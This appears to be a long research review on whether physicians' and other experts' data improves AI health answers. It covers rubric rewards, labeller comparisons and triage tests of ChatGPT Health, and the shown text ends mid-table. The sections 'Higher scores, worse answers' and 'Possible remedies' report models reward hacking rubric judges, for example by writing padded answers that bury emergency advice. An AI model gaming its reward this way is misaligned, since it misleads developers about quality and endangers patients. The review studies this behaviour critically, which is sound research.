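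The HealthBench gains have another weakness. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would have scored higher without giving better answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence in this respect, since that test has an answer key.

### A rubric from about 100 expert judgements

HealthBench required physicians to write criteria for thousands of separate conversations. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at Vanguard, an investment company, tried to use much less expert time in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They trained a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system finds the right documents.

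Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents found would answer the original question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, which they then applied to every question:

- keeping the original meaning (35% of the score)
- keeping names, dates and other key details (25%)
- being specific (25%)
- being well formed (15%)

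Before training, they checked that a judge model using these criteria ranked rewrites in the order that the experts preferred.

Graded rewards like this let the model learn from more questions, because the rewrites in a group are less likely to all get the same score. Suppose the only reward is for whether the search finds the answer, and each rewrite has a 10% chance of success. In a group of eight, all eight will fail 43% of the time. When they do, their rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. In a trial before training, a simple hit-or-miss reward gave the model something to learn from in 6.5% of groups. A finer measure of the search results raised this to 41.4%, and adding the experts' rubric raised it to about 44%.

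Bansal and colleagues trained the same small model with each reward, keeping everything else fixed. When they searched with the users' own questions, an answer appeared in the first three results 71.9% of the time. Training on the finer search measure left this figure unchanged. Adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%, and two other ways of weighting the rubric against the search measure gave similar results. Two judge models not used in the training also gave the final answers higher marks.

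The two-point gain can therefore be attributed to the rubric, but not to expertise, because the researchers did not try a rubric from non-experts or from a language model. They also tested the method on Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions where knowledge of finance gives no obvious advantage. The paper's headline improvement of up to 6% is relative to hit-or-miss training, which was worse than not training on the questions because it lowered the success rate to 68.0%.

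### Higher scores, worse answers

Like a reward model, a rubric only estimates quality, and training can exploit its errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. The judge may accept answers that don't meet the criteria, or the criteria may leave out something important.

To measure the judge's errors, they trained copies of a small model with different judges and had a panel of three stronger models check the verdicts. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, and most of its mistakes were in the model's favour. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had begun to mark as met, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained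 with the weaker judge reached its best score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. Physicians writing criteria for a judge model therefore have good reason to put one requirement in each. For example, "Recommends an ambulance and warns against driving" is safer as two criteria.

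Even with a strong judge during training, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that saw only the answers preferred those of the model before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines this reversal in more detail by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of automatically generated checklists. It measures *coverage*, the score on the criteria that HealthBench's physicians wrote for each conversation, and *appropriateness*, the score on the 34 consensus criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, but a developer who looked only at coverage would have seen an improvement, from 26.6 to 32.1.

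When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion is that the answer must not bury the advice to seek care in a long text. In another case, the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

An experiment on the reward suggests why. The researchers made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured the effect on the reward, on a scale of 100. Naming one more checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless, risky test changed it by 0.3. Both effects are too small to distinguish from noise, since rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. A model could therefore increase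 its reward by mentioning extra items, even if it left out the most important advice.

The size of the drop in appropriateness is uncertain because language models did the grading. The main judge agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another. The drop was only 8 points (from 78.0 to 69.8) with a judge from the same family as the training judge, and 19 points (from 33.7 to 14.4) with a third judge. All three judges scored the trained model lower. Two judges that were given no criteria also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs where their preference was consistent.

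It is also unclear how far the result applies to rubrics written by physicians. The medical checklists in this experiment had about 30 criteria each and no penalties, whereas nearly a third of HealthBench's criteria are penalties. But penalties may not prevent a drop in appropriateness. In the same study, appropriateness still fell by 11 points when a model was trained on science rubrics that included them. In creative writing it rose by 16 points, which the researchers could not explain.

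### Possible remedies

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that changes how the points are added up. A language model sorts each checklist's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical decision. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels that group's points whatever else the answer contains.

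In the chest-pain example, one group could contain the call for an ambulance and the penalty for suggesting a wait, with a combined weight of 15. The explanation and the warning signs would form another, with a weight of 8. Answer B, the one-line instruction, now earns 15 of 23 points (65%), so it correctly ranks above answer C, which never mentions an ambulance and earns 8 points (35%).

The study compared this method with several simpler changes:

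| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up separately | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same, with critical criteria weighted more | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| The same, plus one criterion about appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
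| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, plus one criterion about appropriateness | 35.3 | 43.1 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28 lost points without reducing coverage. A much simpler method, a single overall mark, did equally well. Both scored well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up points across its groups, so a model can still gain by writing more. Answers from the model trained with it averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The judge must also decide whether an answer meets every part of a combined requirement, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges were most likely to make mistakes on this kind of decision.

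Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to things that the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up separate criteria. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 points, which supports the second explanation. But including one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points even when the criteria were still added up separately. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the best of these rewards combined the two changes.

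Training the model to imitate the best of six answers to each question, as scored by a rubric, worked better than any of these methods. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and its HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's. Its score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, fell by 5.7 points. A rubric may therefore be safer for choosing answers to imitate than as a reward to maximise. The choice of answers seems to matter, because imitating expert answers gave the lowest score in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues.

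Developers can also limit how far training goes. Reinforcement learning from comparisons commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* omitted it from its main experiments. A strong penalty kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose by less than two points, so the model had learned little. To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose showing the model the rubric, letting it write answers, and measuring how probable those answers would be if it had not seen the rubric. In their tests, this measure peaked at close to the same point as the panel's scores, and calculating it requires no judge.

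Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains twice on the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) is meant to repair faults in a rubric before training begins. *ClinConsensus*, which is used for testing, has 30 criteria for each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. This threshold stops a model from getting credit for meeting a few easy criteria, but an answer could still pass by meeting ten minor criteria while missing the most important one.

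### Where do the weights come from?

A physician who gives 7 points for mentioning an ambulance and 3 for listing warning signs may not be able to justify those numbers precisely. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical test, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one criterion above another. Different physicians may have used different standards, and nothing formally connects the points to the strength of the medical evidence. A high score might therefore reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the rubric.

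*GAPS* instead generates its criteria automatically from authoritative clinical guidelines, using GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence. Readers can trace each criterion back to a source, which helps when two physicians disagree about a treatment. But strong evidence for a statement does not make it important to a particular patient. For example, there is strong evidence that smoking damages the heart, but a man who may be having a heart attack does not need to hear that before he calls an ambulance. Guidelines are also less useful for judging how to word a warning or when to ask another question, which HealthBench's physicians did try to assess.

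Changing the weights made little difference in the few training experiments that tried it. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 38.8% on HealthBench when trained without the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional, and 37.2% when trained with them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing duplicates left appropriateness almost unchanged. Both experiments used small models and machine-generated rubrics. The choice of weights may matter more in tests, where changing them can change which model ranks first.

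Another way to reduce the role of opinion is to write criteria that a program can check. Bansal and colleagues did this for part of their reward, using a program instead of a judge model to look for a known correct answer in the documents that the search returned. For the man with chest pain, a program could check whether the word "ambulance" appears in the first sentence, which would catch an answer that first mentions it 2,000 characters in. But the same check would also reward a model that began every answer about heartburn with a call for an ambulance. Programs can check such details reliably, but somebody still has to decide which details matter. In the Vanguard experiment, the program's checks alone did not improve search results. The results improved only after the researchers added the experts' criteria.

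## Is expert data better than data from ordinary raters or from AI models?

Answering this question requires an experiment in which specialists, ordinary raters and a language model judge the same material and the rest of the training stays the same. *HelpSteer3-Preference* does not provide this comparison because NVIDIA gave its specialists and generalists different tasks. Few published experiments come close to this design, and most of those involve simple labelling, which is very different from judging a chatbot's medical advice.

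MultiPref, a dataset of preference comparisons, is suitable for comparing experts with ordinary raters. It has four judgements of each pair of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. A researcher could train one reward model on the experts' choices and another on the crowdworkers'. *ResponseRank* addressed a different question, so it used one of the four judgements at random for each pair, which mixed the two groups.

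### Same texts, different labellers

An early comparison found effectively no difference between crowd and expert labels. *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction* (2017) describes a program trained to recognise medical sentences stating that one thing causes another. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.642 with crowdworkers' labels and 0.638 with medical experts' labels. The crowd's figure is the best of several obtained with different cutoffs for combining the workers' answers, so its small lead is weak evidence that the crowd's labels were better.

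*Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) compared labels from experts, two crowdsourcing companies, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by training the same small model on each set. The labels from both companies produced significantly worse models than those from the experts or the GPT models. The experts found ways of using a product in about 30% of the reviews, while the two companies' workers found them in only 24% and 18%. The workers probably missed many of them, and the models trained on their labels learned to miss them too.

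Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, compared four sources of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, a label identifies the topic of an opinion, such as food or service, and classifies the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. The harder task also requires marking the exact words that name the topic. The researchers trained several models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

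| Task and model | Crowdworkers | Students | Language model (Gemma 3) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 85.6 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| Harder task, LLaMA 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| Harder task, MvP (an older method) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| Harder task, Gemma 3 shown 50 examples | 58.6 | 62.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |

In the easier task, it hardly mattered who labelled the data. In the harder one, LLaMA scored 6 points higher with the expert's labels than with the crowdworkers', and MvP scored almost 13 points higher. Gemma did best with Gemma's labels, probably because it had produced them itself, as Donhauser and colleagues point out.

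The expert had other advantages, however. A doctoral student who had helped to produce an earlier set of labels for the same sentences reviewed them, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and removing 10, while the crowdworkers had no existing labels to work from. The student's expertise was also in the labelling rules rather than restaurants. Crowdworkers often marked too many words or split one phrase into several, mistakes that some training might have prevented. Even the two annotators who labelled the test sentences had an agreement score of only 63 on the first batch. It rose to 77 by the last batch, after they had discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

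### Physicians' corrections to a model's rubrics

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for medical advice. They collected 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers, and had three physicians choose the better answer. GPT-5.1 used each question, both answers and the majority's choice to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections, and the two repeated this until both were satisfied.

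Lyu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using either the drafts or the corrected rubrics. They also had GPT-5.1 and physicians condense the corrected rubrics into 119 general principles, such as using calm language when a symptom might be serious. GPT-5.1 then wrote new rubrics from the principles that applied to each question. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench conversations. The last two columns come from a separate medical test.

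| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written by GPT-5.1 from the principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

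The physicians' corrections added 4.1 points on HealthBench and 1.7 on its hard questions, where the drafts alone had already added 16. They added 6.9 points on medical reasoning, but the score for safety and ethics was 3.6 points lower than with the uncorrected drafts. That drop is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' claim that physician supervision makes safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

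The experiment may understate what physicians contribute, because the drafts already drew on their choices between the answers. It may also overstate their contribution, because physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and a model trained on physicians' criteria could score better on that test without giving better advice. The corrected rubrics had also gone through at least one more round of review than the drafts. Lyu and colleagues did not have careful generalists or another language model correct a third set, which would have been necessary to show that this round needed physicians.

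In a study by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics written by a model matched physicians' rubrics only when the model had a reference answer. A model may therefore be able to write a good rubric when it has something reliable to work from, such as a good answer or a physician's choice.

Physicians seem to choose differently from other people. Their choices matched those of the chatbots' original users on only 60% to 64% of the pairs, while guessing would match about half. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. They therefore agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the users.

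### Credentials, tools and instructions

Experts often get more time, clearer instructions and better tools than crowdworkers, and any of these could explain why their data is better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the people the same and changed the conditions they worked in. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, and had the same annotators label three similar batches of comparisons in different ways:

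- The annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. Adding these labels to the training data raised the score by 0.4 points, to 71.4.
- They also saw notes from a language model on the type of task, how far the choice was a matter of taste, and what a good answer would need. This raised the score by 1.1 points, to 72.1.
- They followed a full protocol, which required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves. This raised the score by 3.2 points, to 74.2.

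Before this experiment, the researchers had trained a reward model on each batch and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4 points from unaided labels could therefore be due to differences between batches, but the 3.2 points almost certainly aren't. Credentials can't explain the improvement either, since the same people did all the work.

Part of the improvement may come from the language models that the annotators consulted. But when Liu and colleagues had language models filter the data without human guidance, the score rose by only 0.1 points. Showing the models similar examples that people had labelled added another 0.9 points. In the same tests, labels from people raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting model, less than the 3.2 above.

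These results suggest that developers may waste much of the money they pay for specialists' credentials if they ask the specialists to pick answers without looking anything up. Liu and colleagues didn't vary credentials, so the results don't show that credentials are unimportant. Testing that would take four groups, with specialists and generalists each working both with and without the tools.

Tools probably help generalists most when the answer is easy to look up. A careful generalist who searches for ibuprofen and kidney failure will soon find the warning that the woman with back pain needs. The same generalist would have more trouble looking up whether an answer to the man with the tight chest should explain heart attacks before or after telling him to call an ambulance. Generalists would also have to suspect a problem before they searched for it.

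### Language models as annotators

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could replace the specialists who label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. They gave each model the experts' written guidelines and 200 multiple-choice items from each of five datasets, then compared its answers with labels that experts had agreed on. When the models answered directly, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average agreement with the experts, at 68.7%. It matched them on 86.5% of items in a dataset of legal contracts but only 47% in another legal dataset.

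Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered the average scores of all four models the researchers tried it on. Models designed for reasoning were rarely better by a statistically significant margin. Having three models discuss their answers raised accuracy, and by the end they agreed almost perfectly. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet seldom changed its first answer, even when the other models were right.

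All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better. The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often a single expert would match the agreed label. If an expert would match it 75% of the time, a model's score of 69% is quite good. Tseng and colleagues deliberately left out non-expert people, so their results can't show whether a model is a better substitute for an expert than a crowdworker is.

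*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared communication experts with both crowdworkers and language models. All three groups rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used 21 questions, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. The median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers, who tended to rate the replies too generously.

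The method slightly favored the model because Kumar and colleagues compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than one expert's rating. The model's 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that it was more reliable than an expert. Both the experts and the model also did better on some questions than on others. Experts agreed well on whether a reply asked about the other person's experiences (0.76) but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of them (0.29). The median across questions can therefore be high even when neither source is dependable on some of them.

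On narrow tasks, a model trained on many human judgements can outperform a much more advanced model that only receives instructions. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked language models whether summaries of news articles were supported by their sources. None of them, including GPT-5, had a correlation with human judgements above 0.50, while an older model trained on such judgements reached 0.59. The older model may have benefited from learning the habits of the raters who also supplied the test labels.

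### The expert as author, judge and setter of standards

An expert can write answers, judge or correct someone else's answers, or decide what a good answer must contain. Models may be able to replace experts in some of these roles but not in others.

When OpenAI built HealthBench, it tested how well physicians wrote their own answers and edited answers from its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians in September 2024 could improve answers from OpenAI's older models by editing them, while physicians who wrote answers without help scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians.

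This is some evidence that developers no longer need physicians to write typical chatbot answers. But OpenAI cautions that physicians don't normally write in this style. The scoring also adds up points for separate criteria, which favours long answers, and a busy physician is likely to write short ones. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own. The result is little evidence of whether the models would look after patients better than physicians do.

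Gunjal and colleagues also found that training a model to imitate experts' answers gave disappointing results. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to imitate answers by GPT-5.1, which wrote them using the HealthBench rubric and a physician's ideal answer. The trained model's score rose from 41% to about 52% on the training questions but showed no lasting improvement on new ones. Since a model wrote those answers, the weakness may lie in imitation itself, regardless of who writes the answers.

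Physicians who judge or edit a model's answers can help only if they notice the remaining errors. This becomes harder as models improve, and the model's answer may mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI system's answers with sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the system when it was wrong. Physicians who correct a model's draft rubric could miss its mistakes in the same way. A developer can measure this problem by recording the physicians' opinions before they see the draft, as this study did.

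Developers can also lose expertise through the way they select raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes projects that use raters to extend the researchers' own judgement from projects that treat ratings as evidence about a separate question. It cites DeepMind as an example of the second approach, because DeepMind asked raters whether an answer broke a particular rule, such as one against offering financial advice. Expertise helps raters answer that kind of question. But a company that hires only raters who agree with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may turn away a specialist who disagrees because she knows more.

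Experts are hardest to replace in setting standards. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for generating rubrics with very little expert labour. A language model drafts five rubrics for a question. A judge model uses them to grade answers from a strong model and a weak one, and the method keeps the rubric that best separates the two. It then looks for missing requirements, for example by writing deliberately bad answers that the rubric would fail to catch. Finally, it removes criteria that the weak model meets more often than the strong one.

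Tkachenko and colleagues used these rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,204 HealthBench questions, and tested it on 500 others. It scored 20.5% higher than before training, and 4.5% higher than a copy trained with the best rival method for generating rubrics. They did not train a copy on the physicians' own rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether the generated ones are as good. The experiment still relied on physicians, who wrote both the criteria for scoring the test and the example answers that the method used.

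The generated rubrics often ranked answers differently from the experts' rubrics. For the same eight models' answers to HealthBench questions, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order. Two physicians who wrote rubrics independently might not agree perfectly either. Experts' rubrics also have faults. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one benchmark's chemistry questions because the criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They still recommend that experts review every generated rubric.

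*ClinAlign* suggests a way for experts to set standards with less work. On the same questions, rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote from the 119 principles gave almost the same HealthBench score as rubrics that physicians had corrected one by one. GPT-5.1 then applied the principles to thousands more questions, which raised the score further. However, the principles came from the corrected rubrics, so physicians had to do that detailed work first.

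### When each source does better

How well ordinary raters compare with experts depends mostly on the type of error they make. They did about as well as experts at spotting causal statements and naming the topic of an opinion, which are tasks with simple rules. They did worse when many of them made the same mistake, such as overlooking uses of a product or giving a clumsy attempt at comfort too much credit. Better instructions might correct these shared mistakes, and trying them would cost less than hiring specialists.

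Language models are most likely to replace experts in familiar cases, where they can draw on what experts have already written. A drug approved last month may have a dangerous interaction that appears in neither the model's training data nor a list of principles. An expert then has to decide what a good answer should say. Tkachenko and colleagues also leave open whether their rubrics will still separate good answers from better ones as models improve.

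The cost per item varies greatly. Donhauser and colleagues paid crowdworkers about £0.41 for three people to label a sentence, and estimate that running a language model on one's own computers would cost at most $0.0025. The physicians in *ClinAlign* cost $15,172.80 in total at $24 an hour, or about $2.16 per question. That allowed about five and a half minutes for each question, which seems very little if it covers three preference judgements, a correction and a check. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, offered its experts $250 an hour. At that rate, the same time would have cost about $22 per question.

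A developer could therefore buy about six million of the cheapest machine labels for the price of the physicians' work. But more data may help very little if it is poor. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons to their training data, the reward model did no better than the original.

The value of expert data also depends on whether the result can be checked without an expert. If a program can run the code or a search can confirm the fact, a generalist with good tools may be enough. Where no such check exists, developers can save money by sending experts only the items on which cheaper raters disagree, but they will miss the errors those raters share.

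Gehrmann's results show how common such errors could be. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries, but none of the models he instructed matched the human labels more than 73.9% of the time. The two models therefore made at least 52 errors between them per 100 summaries. Only 11 of those errors can come from summaries on which they disagreed, because exactly one model is wrong when two disagree on a yes-or-no question. They shared the rest, so both were wrong on at least 20 of every 100 summaries. Some of the verdicts counted as errors may be correct and the human labels wrong, since the human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. To find out which, a developer would have to pay experts to check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

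## Has physicians' data made health answers more reliable?

OpenAI has collected far more physicians' judgements than any of the experiments described so far. In June 2026, it reported that more than 260 physicians from 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 example answers from its models, about a hundred times the number of questions in *ClinAlign*. More than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so even a small gain in reliability would matter to many of them.

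### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI's main evidence concerns GPT-5.5 Instant, which it made available to all ChatGPT users in May 2026. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no help from AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of GPT-5.5 Instant and older models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel judged accuracy, communication, completeness, how well each answer followed instructions, and how useful it would be for making a decision. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models. The model's answers were also less likely to miss warning signs, overlook the health care available locally, or fail to ask for necessary information.

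The study compared only written answers, which are just part of a physician's work. In a clinic, the physician could also examine the patient and notice that he was struggling to breathe. The result is still good evidence that physicians prefer the new model's answers to the old ones, since models wrote both sets and the same panel judged them.

OpenAI's other main result is a 71% fall in flagged responses over two months in everyday health conversations, which amount to billions of messages a week. The importance of this relative fall depends on the starting rate. If the monitors had been flagging 100 of every 10,000 responses, the number fell to 29, but if they had been flagging 10, it fell to about 3. Some flags may be mistaken, and the monitors may miss errors that only a specialist would recognise. Shorter answers could also reduce the number of flags, because they contain fewer claims.

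The timing suggests that a new model caused much of the fall. OpenAI had 262 physicians working on HealthBench before May 2025, but the fall took place within two months in 2026, around the release of GPT-5.5 Instant. The physicians' rubrics may have helped OpenAI develop that model, but OpenAI reports no ablation that would show how much. All of these figures come from OpenAI itself.

### The Mount Sinai test

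In January 2026, independent researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, tested an earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions. They began two days after its launch on 7 January. The team studied *triage*, deciding how urgently a patient needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results.

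The researchers sent each of these 60 messages in 16 variations, for a total of 960 conversations. They changed the patient's race and sex, added or left out a comment from family or friends that played down the symptoms, and added or left out an obstacle such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
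- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to choose the correct level for each message. ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), an error called *under-triage*. It also recommended too much care, usually a routine appointment, in 65% of responses to problems that people could safely monitor at home.

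The 52% figure comes from only two conditions. One was an asthma attack that had not responded properly to an inhaler. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. The researchers later added four textbook emergencies, and ChatGPT Health recognised all of them every time.

| Emergency | Responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
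| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) states that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases needing emergency care. If the four textbook emergencies are included, the figure is 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, because the choice of conditions largely determines the result. One of the journal's reviewers argues in the published *Peer Review File* (2026) that the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times, since most of the variations hardly affected the answers.

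The asthma result is still worrying because the explanations show that ChatGPT Health had often identified the danger. In one response, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but then played this down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Extra information may have made the ketoacidosis answers worse. All five mistakes occurred when the message included laboratory results, and in several of them ChatGPT Health called the patient's normal potassium or kidney function reassuring. In these answers, it misjudged which facts mattered most.

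Comments from family or friends affected recommendations in borderline cases, where the physicians considered two levels acceptable. The recommendation changed in 13% of responses with such a comment and 3% of those without one, though nearly all of the changed recommendations were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a clinically important difference.

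### Crisis alerts

ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line's details when a user may be at risk of suicide. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 14 messages, each in 16 variations, and the banner appeared for only four of the messages. One of the four produced it in all 16 variations. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to that message, the banner never appeared, although the results had no bearing on the patient's risk.

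Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, described the alerts in Mount Sinai's press release as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they were inconsistent. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to people who had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and 23 of 96 (24%) to people who had active thoughts but no method. Those figures fit his description, but the difference depends on a few messages. But the banner was rarest, at 2 of 32 responses (6%), in the scenario with only passive thoughts of suicide, which the supplement places in the lowest risk group.

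The banner may also depend on separate software that decides when to show it. If so, better training data for the chatbot might not fix the problem. In the scenario where laboratory results suppressed the banner, the written answers still consistently recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable.

### What the test can show about physicians' data

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a finished product, so they could not measure what physicians had contributed to it. They note that OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which covers emergency referrals. Physicians' involvement did not prevent the asthma errors, but a version developed without physicians might have made more errors.

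The results don't contradict OpenAI's later claims about GPT-5.5 Instant either, because ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini when it was tested, according to the study's supplement. OpenAI may have corrected the errors by June, but its panel's ratings can't show whether it did, because they cover a different set of conversations.

### Did the format cause the errors?

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners. The Mount Sinai prompt required the system to choose a single letter, explain its choice in no more than 150 words and use only the information in the message. The system had to choose a letter even when it would normally ask a question, which a real user could answer and so get better advice.

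Researchers in Australia tested whether these restrictions mattered. The title of their paper's first version, released in March 2026, claimed that the format of the test, not the models' ability, caused the failures. The revised version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a larger experiment and makes a more cautious claim.

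The original experiment included a new asthma case, which five models answered 25 times when they had to choose a letter and 25 times in their own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when choosing a letter and all 25 times in its own words. For Google's models, the count was 6 with letters and 25 in free text for Gemini 3 Flash, and 0 and 25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

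The larger experiment used the 60 Mount Sinai messages without varying details such as race and family comments. The researchers also rewrote each message in a patient's style without changing the facts, and a clinician checked the new versions. They tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 and the same Claude and Gemini models. When a model answered in prose, two judge models assigned the answer to one of the four levels. The table combines the six models' results and shows how often they recommended going to the emergency department immediately. Where the judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

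| Emergency | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, prose | Patient's wording, prose | Patient's wording, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
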